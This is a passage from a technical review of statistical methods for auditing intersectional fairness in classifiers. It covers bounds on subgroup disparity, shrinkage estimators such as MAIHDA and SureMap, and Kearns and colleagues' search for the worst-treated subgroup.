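The proof uses *Chebyshev's inequality*, by which at most a fraction σ²/t² of people have a value of L more than t from the average. For all but a fraction δ of people, the product formula then gives the subgroup's rate to within a factor of e^(s\*/√δ) in either direction, apart from a constant that is the same for everyone. Each comparison involves two people, so each is allowed only δ/2, which multiplies the error term s\*/√δ by √2. The term also doubles, because the formula may be too low for one person's subgroup and too high for the other's.

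The bound is loose even when s\* is small. If s\* is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the first term adds 1.26 to the log ratio, which multiplies the ratio by about 3.5. An auditor whose single-attribute ratios combine to 1.875 could conclude only that 95% of comparisons have a ratio below about 6.6.

A second bound, ε₂, halves the error term by using the fact that no subgroup's rate can exceed 100%. With d attributes, it is

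ε₂ = √2 × s\*/√δ + γ + the largest value, over predictions, of Σ log( P(y)^(1−1/d) / lowest P(y | aₖ) ),

where γ is the total correlation in the population minus the average total correlation among people with the same prediction.

The table applies both bounds to three small examples, with δ = 0.05. All figures are ratios rather than logarithms.

| Example | True largest ratio | Ratio from single attributes | Limit from ε₁ | Limit from ε₂ |
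|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent age and disability, selection rates from 32% to 60% | 1.875 | 1.875 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Counterexample with equal single-attribute rates | 3 | 1 | 410 | 36 |
| Correlated age and disability, selection rates from 15% to 40% | 2.67 | 4.75 | 1.5 billion | 170,000 |

In the last example, the bounds are useless even though only two attributes are correlated and the employer's bias against each has a separate effect. An upper bound is informative only if it is below the largest ratio the auditor already thought possible.

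Chebyshev's inequality is loose because it holds for any distribution with a given standard deviation. Molina and Loiseau also derive a tighter bound from Chernoff's inequality, which uses more information about the distribution, but this bound requires quantities that are harder to estimate and an optimisation problem that is harder to solve.

An auditor can estimate s\* without records from every subgroup, which is its main advantage. Molina and Loiseau show in Proposition 3.4 that the squared error of its main ingredient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the total number of records. This rate assumes a fixed number of subgroups. Their proof includes a bias that can grow with the number of subgroups, so the estimate may be poor when there are more subgroups than records.

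### Grouping dependent attributes

The sum of single-attribute log ratios, without the error term, can also be used to estimate u\*. Molina and Loiseau call this estimate u_I. As the table shows, it can be too low when a classifier combines attributes and too high when the attributes are correlated.

They improve it by merging dependent attributes. If age and disability are correlated, the auditor can treat them as one attribute with four values and measure the selection rate for each value directly. In the correlated example, this gives the true ratio of 2.67 instead of 4.75. If ethnicity and language are also correlated, the auditor can merge them too. The auditor then needs records for the four combinations within each pair, rather than for all 16 combinations of the four attributes. The formula is exact if the merged attributes are independent of each other, both in the population and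 among people with the same prediction.

There are 4,140 ways to divide eight attributes into blocks, and over 50 trillion ways to divide 20. Molina and Loiseau therefore use a *greedy algorithm*, which makes the best available merger at each step:

1. Treat each attribute as its own block.
2. Consider every merger of two blocks, and reject any that would create a combination with too few records for some prediction.
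3. Make the remaining merger that gives the lowest s\*.
4. Repeat until no merger has enough data.

For eight attributes, the algorithm considers at most 84 mergers. It may not find the best grouping, and a merger can occasionally increase s\*. As the dataset grows, more mergers become possible. With enough data, the algorithm puts all the attributes in one block and measures every subgroup directly, so its estimate converges to the true u\*, whereas the ungrouped estimate is not guaranteed to converge to u\*.

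### Tests on census and synthetic data

To test the estimates, Molina and Loiseau needed a population in which they could calculate u\*. They used 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census and trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict poverty. They found about 100 sets of eight attributes for which every subgroup received both predictions at least once, and chose 12 of these sets. The attributes included sex, Hispanic origin and whether a person spoke a language other than English at home.

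They then drew samples of 100 to 2,000 people, 20 times for each size. Eight attributes give at least 256 subgroups, so even the largest samples had fewer than eight people per subgroup on average.

The true values of u\* ranged from about 2 to 6, which means that one subgroup received some prediction between 7 and 400 times as often as another. Chance may explain part of these differences, because a subgroup could qualify with a single person receiving one of the predictions, and an extreme rate in a very small subgroup counts fully towards u\*.

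On average, u_I was reasonably close to u\*, and grouping made it more accurate. The main alternative was a Bayesian estimate, which adds a fixed number of imaginary records to every subgroup to avoid zero counts. With 2,000 real records, this estimate barely changed when the true u\* changed, because it depended mostly on how many imaginary records Molina and Loiseau had added. In some settings its error looked small only because the nearly constant estimate happened to be close to the true values.

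The bounds did much worse. After grouping, the average s\* was between roughly 1.25 and 2.75, depending on the sample size. With the δ of 0.1 that Molina and Loiseau used, the error term in ε₁ adds between 11 and 25 to the log ratio, which multiplies the ratio itself by about 70,000 or more. Molina and Loiseau concede that the bounds "are not very effective" and value them mainly for explaining how subgroup bias relates to single-attribute bias. They advise against using the bounds when every subgroup has at least one record.

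In the second test, Molina and Loiseau generated random subgroup rates for 12 synthetic populations with ten attributes each. Each single-attribute rate was an average over 512 subgroups, so the high and low rates cancelled out and the average was close to 50%. The ungrouped estimate was therefore close to zero, and they left it out of the comparison. The estimate of s\* still converged much faster than the Bayesian estimate of u\*.

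The approximation therefore works only if the bias against subgroups also appears in the single-attribute rates. It did in the census data, where the predicted outcome was poverty, but an auditor with a small sample cannot tell in advance whether it will in another dataset. Results from one set of census records and one classifier are too little evidence to show how often this happens.

### Who can fall outside the guarantee

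A limit on most comparisons may leave the smallest subgroups unprotected. Suppose an employer selects half the applicants from every subgroup except one, which makes up 1% of the pool and from which it selects nobody. The true u\* is infinite. But comparisons involve only people who received the same prediction, so this subgroup appears only in comparisons of rejection rates, where 100% against 50% gives a ratio of 2. Comparisons involving the subgroup make up about 2% of the total and the rest show no gap, so with δ = 0.05 the employer counts as perfectly fair.

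People who make up a fraction f of the population appear in at most a fraction 2f of comparisons, so with δ = 0.1, a classifier can treat 5% of people arbitrarily badly and still meet the definition. If there are 1,024 subgroups of equal size, that 5% could include 51 whole subgroups.

Molina and Loiseau defend the definition on practical grounds. They argue that guaranteeing fairness for every one of very many subgroups may reduce accuracy while helping almost nobody. In their view, an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is arguably fair "to an extent", and an organisation might be able to compensate that person directly. A company would also gain little from a guarantee about clients it almost never has, and if its clientele changed, the measure would change too. For a continuous attribute, the worst case can be infinite even under a bell-shaped distribution, which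 makes u\* useless for comparing two classifiers.

They also argue that their definition is better than Kearns and colleagues' definition, which multiplies each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population. Suppose one subgroup contains 1% of people and 990 others contain 0.1% each. In the first case, a classifier selects everyone in the large subgroup and half of each small one. In the second, it selects everyone in the large subgroup and in half of the small ones, and nobody in the rest. The disparity for the other 99% of people is about a hundred times larger in the second case, but the weighted measure is the same in both because the large subgroup determines it. A limit on most comparisons would detect the change.

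This is a good argument against weighting by size, but it is less convincing for very small subgroups. An organisation can compensate people only if it knows whom it has harmed, and a guarantee about most comparisons does not identify them. A company may also have few clients from a subgroup because it has been turning that subgroup's members away. An auditor can choose a smaller δ to protect smaller subgroups, but this makes Theorem 3.2 even weaker. With s\* = 0.1, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the factor that the error term contributes from 3.5 to about 7,700.

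### Later work

Molina and Loiseau expected tighter bounds to require further assumptions about the distribution, and probably to no longer show how subgroup bias depends on single attributes. Nobody appears to have published a tighter version of Theorem 3.2 since. A survey summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists probabilistic fairness among six notions of intersectional fairness. *Beyond base metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of how to aggregate subgroup disparities as an often overlooked part of fairness assessment.

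Information measures have also been used in training. *MIFair* penalises a classifier according to the mutual information between its predictions and people's subgroups, which is zero when the predictions are independent of subgroup. On the Adult data, increasing the penalty reduced the gaps between subgroups until every pair was within 0.2 of equality. The penalty reduces measured bias in the training data but doesn't provide the upper limit on subgroup bias that Molina and Loiseau were looking for.

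## Borrowing data from related subgroups

*Shrinkage* combines a subgroup's own records with data from other people. It pulls a noisy subgroup estimate towards a prediction made from more data, more strongly when the subgroup is smaller. A raw subgroup rate uses only the subgroup's records, and Molina and Loiseau's approximation uses them only if the auditor has merged all the attributes that define the subgroup.

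### Ten people and a prediction

Suppose an employer selected two of the ten applicants in one subgroup, a rate of 20%. A regression on all the applicants predicts a rate of 40% for this subgroup, based on the separate effect of each group its members belong to. The auditor has to decide how much weight to give each rate.

The observed rate contains sampling noise. If the true rate is near 40%, the variance of a rate measured on ten people is 0.4 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.024, which is a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The prediction contains no such noise to speak of, but it is wrong to the extent that the subgroup departs from its groups' pattern. Suppose true subgroup rates typically differ from their predictions by 10 points, a variance of 0.01. Evans and colleagues give the weight for the subgroup's own rate as

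R = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₑ²/n),

where σᵤ² is the variance of the true departures, σₑ² is the variance of one person's outcome and n is the size of the subgroup. Here R is 0.01 / 0.034 = 0.29, so the shrunken estimate is 0.29 × 20% + 0.71 × 40% = 34%.

The table gives the estimate for other subgroup sizes and values of σᵤ, with the observed rate fixed at 20% and the prediction at 40%.

| Typical difference between true rates and predictions (σᵤ) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
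|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 38.1% | 29.8% | 21.8% |
| 10 points | 34.1% | 23.9% | 20.5% |
| 20 points | 27.5% | 21.1% | 20.1% |

The auditor can estimate σᵤ from all the subgroups together, but not from one alone. If the differences between observed and predicted values for subgroups of ten people have a variance of 0.034, and sampling noise accounts for 0.024 of it, the remaining 0.01 reflects real departures from the predictions.

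With a σᵤ of 10 points, the raw rates of ten-person subgroups are typically off by 15 points, the predictions by 10 and the shrunken estimates by 8. These are averages over many subgroups, but for a subgroup whose true rate is 20%, shrinkage raises the typical error from 13 points to 15.

### Foulds and colleagues' Bayesian models

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, used shrinkage to estimate the largest log ratio between subgroup rates, which Molina and Loiseau call u\*. They illustrate the problem of small subgroups with the Adult census data, where the smaller gender group has 9,216 people but the smallest combination of gender, nationality and race has five.

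A single subgroup with no selections makes the largest ratio infinite. The simplest remedy is a *Dirichlet prior*, which for a yes-or-no decision estimates each rate as

(number selected + α) / (n + 2α).

This amounts to adding 2α imaginary applicants to every subgroup and supposing that the employer selected half of them. With α = 1, the subgroup of ten has an estimated rate of 3/12, or 25%. The method assumes nothing about interactions and borrows no data from related subgroups, because it treats each subgroup alone. It also pulls every rate towards 50%, even if the employer selects hardly anyone.

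An empty subgroup contains only the imaginary applicants, so the estimate is α/2α, or 50%. If the employer selects 10% of every subgroup that has members, an auditor who includes an empty one will find a ratio of 5 between subgroups, although the employer has treated nobody differently. The choice of α matters almost as much when a small subgroup has no selections. If the employer selects none of the ten people in one subgroup and half of another, the estimated ratio is 6 with α = 1, 51 with α = 0.1 and 501 with α = 0.01. This is why the Bayesian estimate in Molina and Loiseau's census test mostly reflected the number of imaginary records.

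Foulds and colleagues' own proposal is *hierarchical logistic regression*. For subgroup j, with its group memberships coded as xⱼ,

log-odds of selection in subgroup j ~ Normal(c + β·xⱼ, σ²).

The mean of this distribution is an ordinary logistic regression on the groups, and σ has the same role as σᵤ. Each subgroup can have its own interaction on the log-odds scale, but the model treats the interactions as draws from one bell curve and estimates its width from the data. A subgroup with no data gets the regression's prediction instead of 50%.

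Whether the extra term for each subgroup helps depends on how finely the auditor divides people. In the 2018 experiments, Foulds and colleagues merged the rarest racial categories, and a Bayesian logistic regression with no interactions predicted held-out data slightly better than the hierarchical model in seven of eight comparisons. The 2020 version of *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* kept the categories separate, and the hierarchical model predicted best in about 80% of the tests on the Adult and COMPAS data.

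The gains were largest when subgroups had the least data. With all 40 nationalities included, the Adult data had 157 usable subgroups. Raw rates from the training data differed from the test rates by 24 percentage points on average, while the hierarchical model's estimates differed by 12. Much of the remaining difference may be noise in the test rates. The Dirichlet prior also came within 12 points, so on this test smoothing with that prior worked about as well as modeling the groups.

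Foulds and colleagues also estimated the largest log ratio from only 1% of each dataset and compared it with estimates from the full data:

| Method | Error on 1% of Adult | Error on 1% of COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 2.295 | 1.524 |
| Dirichlet prior | 0.093 | 0.923 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.089 | 0.153 |

An error of 2.295 in the logarithm is about a factor of ten in the ratio. On COMPAS, where 1% of the data is about 72 people, borrowing from related subgroups clearly did better than adding imaginary people. The reference value was the median of all the models' estimates on the full data, so the comparison measures agreement with a consensus rather than accuracy. In a separate test on partly artificial data, where the true ratio was known, the hierarchical model was again the closest overall.

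The order of the calculation matters too. An auditor can compute the largest ratio for each plausible set of rates and take the median, or average the rates first and compute the largest ratio once. Foulds and colleagues found that the first method sometimes gave estimates far from the truth. Each plausible set of rates contains some noise, and taking the largest ratio picks out the noisiest pair.

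### MAIHDA

Epidemiologists reached almost the same model from a different starting point. Their method, multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA), treats people as belonging to subgroups, as pupils belong to schools. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity*, a study of UK Biobank participants, traces the broader framework to research on places and institutions. Evans proposed the intersectional version in 2015.

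For person i in subgroup j, the model is

yᵢⱼ = β₀ + β₁x₁ⱼ + … + βₚxₚⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ.

The β terms are the separate effects of the groups, uⱼ is the subgroup's interaction, and eᵢⱼ is the individual's difference from the subgroup average. The model assumes that the uⱼ follow a bell curve with variance σᵤ². For yes-or-no outcomes, the separate effects and uⱼ add up to the log-odds, as in hierarchical logistic regression.

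In their simulated health survey, Evans and colleagues needed 13 coefficients and one variance to describe 384 subgroups. A regression with every possible interaction would need 384 coefficients. They first fitted a version of the model without the group effects, which shrinks every subgroup's estimate towards the overall average. The raw subgroup averages for HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, ran from 23.5 to 53.8 mmol/mol, and shrinkage narrowed this range to 34.2 to 48.1. When the group effects are added, a small subgroup's estimate moves towards the value those effects predict for it instead of the overall average.

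MAIHDA also provides two summary figures. The *variance partition coefficient*, σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σₑ²), is the share of total variation that lies between subgroups. It equals the weight R for a subgroup with one member. The *proportional change in variance* is the share of σᵤ² that disappears when the analyst adds the group effects. If σᵤ² falls from 10 to 1, the separate effects account for 90% of the differences between subgroups, and Evans and colleagues attribute the other 10% to interaction. This reading is contested. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues disputed what MAIHDA models reveal about intersectional disadvantage, and that Evans and colleagues called the concerns unfounded.

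*Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* compared MAIHDA with other methods on simulated data with 192 subgroups. With 50,000 people, or about 260 per subgroup, every method except a decision tree was accurate and did better than a regression without interactions. In smaller samples, the regression without interactions beat most methods, but not MAIHDA. Raw subgroup rates were poor estimates, and a regression with every interaction often failed to produce any. An auditor with small subgroups therefore does better to ignore interactions than to estimate each one freely, and MAIHDA avoids having to choose between the two.

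### Structured regression

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, apply shrinkage to any measure of an AI system's performance, such as its error rate. Let Zₐ be the raw figure for subgroup a and nₐ its size. The method chooses the coefficients θ that minimise

Σ (nₐ/σ²) × (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² + λ Σ |θⱼ|.

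The first sum measures how well the model fits the raw figures, with more weight on larger subgroups. The second, known as the *lasso*, penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. The list φₐ has an indicator for each group and an indicator for each complete subgroup. The auditor can also include facts about the subgroup's members, such as their average number of hospital visits.

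Because every subgroup has its own indicator, the model can represent any pattern of interactions, but each interaction has to improve the fit by enough to outweigh its penalty. The method therefore suits cases in which a few subgroups depart from a pattern that the rest follow. The estimates equal the raw figures when λ is zero, and every subgroup gets the same average when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the model on nine tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. Unlike MAIHDA, the method also shrinks the separate effects of the groups.

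They tested structured regression on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. From 73,988 admissions they drew samples of 5,000 and estimated six performance measures for 32 combinations of race, gender and age. One sample contained 2,689 women but only six Hispanic women over 80. Structured regression was much more accurate than raw figures, especially for subgroups of at most 25 people. Averaged over all subgroups, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and they were up to 20% narrower than the standard intervals.

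Two much older methods did about as well. The James–Stein estimator moves every subgroup the same fraction of the way towards the overall average, and the empirical Bayes estimator uses the weight R with the overall average as the prediction. Neither considers which subgroups share a group. Structured regression tended to be slightly better for small subgroups and empirical Bayes for large ones, so most of the gain on these data came from shrinking the estimates, whichever method was used. Herlihy and colleagues prefer their own method because it comes with confidence intervals and can include other explanations for a disparity.

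Herlihy and colleagues also used regression to test for interactions. Their second dataset has 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers, transcribed by five commercial systems. The systems made the most errors for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. When the researchers treated each clip as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender. The interaction was not significant when they counted each speaker once, and separate, additive effects of race and gender explained the differences. They accept only the additive result because clips from the same speaker are not independent evidence.

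These tests can also produce false positives. In one of four artificial datasets, outcomes depended only on how many diagnoses a subgroup's patients had, yet the test found a highly significant interaction between age and race.

### SureMap

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, start from a description of how subgroups resemble each other. For sex s and age a, their model of a subgroup's true error rate is

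μ = θ + τ₀z + τ₁z(s) + τ₂z(a) + τ₃z(s, a).

Each z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. Everyone shares the first z, subgroups of the same sex share the second, subgroups of the same age share the third, and each subgroup has its own value of the last. The τs set the typical size of each kind of effect. If τ₁ is large and τ₂ is small, the estimate for young women borrows mainly from data on older women and hardly at all from data on young men. The model also allows interactions, whose typical size is τ₃.

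To choose the τs, SureMap uses *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*, which estimates a method's average squared error without knowing the true rates. Apart from constants, it is

(squared distance between the estimates and the raw rates) − 2 × (total amount of shrinkage),

with larger subgroups counting more in the distance. The first term alone would favour no shrinkage, because the raw rates fit themselves perfectly. The second term corrects for this, since estimates that follow the data closely also follow its noise. The auditor does not have to set any data aside for tuning, which is useful when some subgroups have only a few records. The calculation does assume that sampling noise follows a bell curve, which is a rough description of ten yes-or-no outcomes.

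Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on three datasets, one at a time. It was clearly more accurate than structured regression and the other methods on diabetes records and on Adult, where they tested the language model Llama 3 70B. On recordings from the Common Voice project, it did about as well as a James–Stein estimator. When data were extremely scarce, using the overall average for every subgroup worked best.

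The larger gains came from borrowing across datasets. When several customers audit the same AI system on their own users, SureMap can use their subgroup averages to set θ, the starting prediction for each subgroup. Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californian census data and audited it in 50 other states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap roughly halved the error of the raw rates in a typical state, though it increased the error in two. On 20 collections of speech recordings, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. With only one additional dataset, it beat every method that used a single dataset.

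Tests that removed parts of SureMap's model showed that most of the improvement came from the effect that everyone shares and the effects of single groups. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse when SureMap had only one dataset. This favours treating each attribute's effect as separate, as a first approximation, at least for error rates in census data.

In their tests, Khodak and colleagues left out subgroups with fewer than 40 records in the full data because they could not establish the true rate, so the score does not cover the rarest combinations. They also used at most three attributes. The model has one τ for every possible set of attributes, or 1,024 for ten attributes, and the tests do not show whether the tuning would still work at that scale.

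### What replaces independent membership

Diana and Tolbert had to assume that membership in one group is independent of membership in another because they used averages over whole groups, which mix the biases against different groups. Regression models use each person's full combination of attributes, so they can compare people who differ in one attribute but match on the rest.

In the earlier pool where age and disability were correlated, the marginal rates exaggerated the effect of age. A regression with multiplied effects recovers the true effect by comparing older and younger applicants with the same disability status. The correlation makes this estimate less precise than it would be if the groups were independent, because only 100 of the 1,000 applicants are over 60 without a disability. If every older applicant were disabled and no younger one were, no regression could separate the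 two effects.

These methods replace the assumption of independent membership with one about the interactions, called *exchangeability*. Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* as the belief, before seeing the data, that the names of the interactions do not indicate which will be large. MAIHDA, for example, assumes that the interaction for disabled women over 60 comes from the same bell curve as the one for young men without a disability. An auditor who knows that an employer has a history of rejecting disabled women does not believe this, and can give the interaction for disabled women its own unshrunken term.

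Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than separate effects because it allows interactions. Testing it requires outcomes from the smallest subgroups, whereas independent membership can be checked by counting people. Whether exchangeability holds also depends on the scale. If a model adds biases that actually multiply, the interactions will be largest where several strong biases meet, so exchangeability fails because knowing which groups are involved helps predict the size of the interaction.

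### The subgroup that breaks the pattern

The main objection to shrinkage is that it hides the people whom intersectional audits are meant to find. Suppose there are 64 subgroups of ten people, and the broader groups they belong to predict a selection rate of 40% for each. The employer selects 40% of the people in 63 subgroups and nobody in the last. The average squared departure from the prediction is 0.4² / 64 = 0.0025, so σᵤ is 5 points and R is 0.09. An auditor would estimate the excluded subgroup's rate at 36%. With 100 people in each subgroup, the estimate would still be 20%. Shrinkage pulls the excluded subgroup's estimate closer to 40% when the other subgroups fit the prediction better.

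Khodak and colleagues concede that their estimates are biased towards "less disparity" and could make a system look fairer than it is. Evans and colleagues point out that if all the smallest subgroups belong to one minority, the model moves that minority's estimates furthest towards the prediction.

One reply is that the raw rate isn't reliable evidence of exclusion either. Even if the employer selected people from every subgroup at a 40% rate, there would be a 32% chance that at least one of the 64 subgroups had no one selected. This is a reason to doubt that zero selections among ten people shows exclusion, but it doesn't help the subgroup when the exclusion is real.

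A better reply is to replace the bell curve, which makes very large interactions almost impossible if most are small. The *horseshoe prior* assumes that most interactions are close to zero but a few may be very large, so the model can leave a large one unshrunk if the data support it.

The best evidence on whether this works comes from work on clinical trials, where researchers want to know whether a drug that helps patients on average fails in some group. In *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024) simulated trials of 1,000 patients. Each patient had ten attributes, some correlated, which defined 25 overlapping groups. Each group was based on a single attribute, so the results are only indirect evidence about combinations of attributes.

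Across six scenarios, the horseshoe prior reduced the overall error by 10% to 41%. Nearly all of the improvement was in groups where the drug's effect was close to the average. In those groups, the average error fell from 0.22 to 0.14 on the study's log scale. In groups where the effect differed noticeably from the average, the error was 0.23 with shrinkage and 0.24 without. The 95% intervals contained the true effect 96% of the time in groups close to the average, but 89% of the time in groups that differed from it, and 78% in the worst case. The objection is therefore right about the intervals, which are least reliable for the groups that matter most.

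Yet shrinkage was better at identifying the exception. In one scenario, the drug worked in every group except one, which contained 30% of patients. That group had the worst raw estimate in 51% of the simulated trials and the worst horseshoe estimate in 65%. Raw estimates for small groups vary so much that one of them often looks worst by chance, and shrinkage moves these back towards the average. The kind of shrinkage made a large difference. A *ridge* penalty, which penalises the squares of the interactions, identified the group only 20% of the time. SureMap and MAIHDA use bell curves, which also correspond to squared penalties. But when Wolbers and colleagues used a fully Bayesian model with a bell curve in 2026, it identified the group 62% of the time, so the bell curve alone does not explain the ridge penalty's poor result.

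### One attribute at a time or all together

The 2026 study by Wolbers and colleagues compares two ways to borrow data between subgroups. A *one-way* model takes a single attribute, such as region, and shrinks its groups' estimated effects towards the overall effect. The analyst fits a separate model for each attribute. A *global* model includes every attribute's interaction with the treatment.

A one-way model assumes exchangeability only among the groups of one attribute, which is easier to believe. But an attribute may have only two to five groups, too few to estimate well how much they differ, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. A global model can estimate variation from 10 to 30 interactions, but it has to treat the interactions for sex and those for region as exchangeable.

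The table gives the results for the scenario in which the drug fails in one group. The ranges cover different settings for the amount of shrinkage.

| Method | Error in the failing group | How often its 95% interval contained the truth | How often that group had the worst estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.20 | 95% | 51% |
| One-way models | 0.22–0.28 | 82–93% | 63–67% |
| Global models with a horseshoe prior | 0.28–0.31 | 73–81% | 65% |
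| Same overall effect for every group | 0.41 | 15% | – |

For an auditor who already suspects a particular group, the raw estimate is the most accurate and its interval is the most reliable. But most auditors don't know in advance which group to suspect, and they report whichever looks worst. The raw 95% interval for that group contained its true effect only 81% of the time, because chance has often exaggerated the result of the group that looks worst. The shrunken intervals contained the true effect 89% to 93% of the time.

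Across all scenarios, shrinkage reduced the error by 8% to 43%. Global models tended to have lower overall error, while one-way models had less bias and better intervals in groups that departed from the average. In a second simulation, with 500 patients and a continuous outcome, global models identified the group with the weakest effect 89% to 90% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for one-way models and 70% without shrinkage. Much of that advantage came from removing noise rather than from sharing information about interactions, because global models also adjust for every attribute that affects the outcome regardless of treatment. When Wolbers and colleagues gave the one-way models the same adjustment, they identified the group 87% to 89% of the time.

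The choice of model can change the conclusion considerably, as the GALLIUM trial shows. It compared two treatments in 1,202 patients with follicular lymphoma, and the newer one reduced the rate of progression or death by about a third. Among low-risk patients, the raw estimate was a 17% increase, with an interval from a 37% reduction to a 119% increase. Only 40 of these patients had progressed or died, and nobody had predicted that the drug would fail in this group. One-way models estimated a reduction of 11% to 28%, depending on the prior, and global models estimated a reduction of 25% to 32%. Wolbers and colleagues recommend publishing the shrunken estimates alongside the raw ones and repeating the analysis with several priors, so that readers can see how much of a group's result comes from its own patients.

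## Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

Shrinkage gives an auditor an estimate for every subgroup. An auditor who only needs to know whether a process treats any subgroup badly can instead search for the subgroup with the largest disparity. Kearns and colleagues proposed this search in their paper on fairness gerrymandering. They weight each disparity by the subgroup's size, which makes the result reliable but leaves small minorities with little protection.

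### Weighting disparity by size

Kearns and colleagues define the unfairness of a subgroup as

(subgroup's share of all people) × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate|.

A process is *γ-fair* if this product is at most γ for every subgroup in a collection that the auditor chose beforehand. A second version compares false positive rates, and the share then counts only subgroup members whose true label is negative.

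Suppose an employer selects half of 10,000 applicants but only 10% of a subgroup of 50. The subgroup makes up 0.5% of applicants and its disparity is 40 percentage points, so its unfairness is 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002. At the overall rate, the employer would have selected 25 people from the subgroup instead of five. The difference of 20 is 0.2% of the 10,000 decisions, which is the same 0.002.

Selection rates are noisier for small subgroups, but multiplying by the subgroup's share of applicants reduces the noise by more than the small sample increases it. The table shows this for 10,000 applicants and an overall selection rate of 50%.

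| Share of applicants | People | 95% margin for the disparity | 95% margin for share × disparity | Disparity needed to reach 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | ±2.0 points | ±0.0039 | 5 points |
| 5% | 500 | ±4.3 points | ±0.0021 | 20 points |
| 1% | 100 | ±9.8 points | ±0.0010 | Impossible |
| 0.5% | 50 | ±13.8 points | ±0.0007 | Impossible |
| 0.1% | 10 | ±31 points | ±0.0003 | Impossible |

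These margins are for a single subgroup chosen in advance. A search tends to pick subgroups whose disparities are exaggerated by chance, so the auditor needs a margin that holds simultaneously for every subgroup searched. Kearns and colleagues point out that this takes surprisingly little data. With d yes-or-no attributes, a dataset of size proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate the product for all 2^d combinations to within ε.

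### Who the weighting leaves out

With γ = 0.01, this employer could reject every member of any subgroup that makes up less than 2% of applicants and still count as fair, because the disparity cannot exceed 50 points. A more selective employer could exclude an even larger subgroup. If it selects 10% of applicants overall, rejecting everyone in a subgroup creates a disparity of only 10 points, so that subgroup could make up a tenth of all applicants.

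Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) raise this objection in *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space*. They argue that the communities least represented in a dataset are often the most marginalised, so a measure that overlooks small subgroups overlooks the people who most need protection. Foulds and colleagues' measure, the largest log ratio between subgroup rates, has no term for subgroup size for a similar reason.

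Kearns and colleagues reply that some allowance for small subgroups is "necessary from a statistical estimation perspective". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that a subgroup of a few people may provide no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the observed disparity. In the earlier example of 1,024 subgroups, even an unbiased process leaves some ten-person subgroups with one success or none.

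This is a good defence for subgroups of ten, but not for the subgroup of 50. If the employer treated those 50 people like everyone else, the probability of selecting five or fewer would be about two in a billion. The data show the bias clearly, and the employer passes only because γ is the same for subgroups of every size. Lowering γ to just under 0.002 would catch this case, but then chance differences in large subgroups would often exceed the limit. The auditor would need a separate limit for each subgroup, based on its sampling error, which amounts to a significance test.

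Significance tests do not protect the smallest subgroups either. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a training method that mainly penalises disparities too large to be noise, but acknowledges that a real disparity in a small subgroup may not be certified as more than noise. The method then leaves that disparity largely uncorrected.

### Why the search is hard

An auditor can check every combination of a few attributes, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large as attributes are added. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfair subgroup is about as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, the machine learning problem of finding a simple rule that predicts labels better than chance, even if no simple rule predicts them perfectly. Here, the labels are the classifier's decisions, and the rule may use only the protected attributes.

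The two problems match because an unfair subgroup helps predict decisions. In the earlier example, a classifier selects only Black men and white women. Black men are a quarter of the population and have a disparity of 50 points, so their unfairness is 0.125. Guessing "selected" for Black men and "rejected" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing without the attributes. Conversely, a rule that predicts decisions better than chance identifies a subgroup whose selection rate differs from the overall rate.

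Computer scientists had already shown that agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for rules as simple as "female and over 60". Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, therefore, no algorithm can audit every dataset in time polynomial in the number of attributes. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) reports that progress since then has come mostly for collections of subgroups small enough to list, while auditing of very large collections has stagnated. Common learning methods still often succeed on real data, and Kearns and colleagues use them as auditors.

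### Training against an auditor

To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set two programs against each other, a Learner and an Auditor. In each round:

1. The Learner trains a classifier to minimise its errors plus penalties for the unfair subgroups found so far.
2. The Auditor takes the average of all the classifiers so far and searches for the subgroup with the greatest unfairness.
3. If that unfairness exceeds γ, the Learner's next objective includes a penalty for it.

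The result is a randomised classifier, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. If both programs solved their tasks perfectly, the procedure would approach the lowest error that any γ-fair mixture of classifiers can achieve. In practice, both use linear regression as a shortcut. The Auditor's subgroups are also linear. It gives each protected attribute a weight, and everyone whose weighted total exceeds a cutoff belongs to the subgroup.

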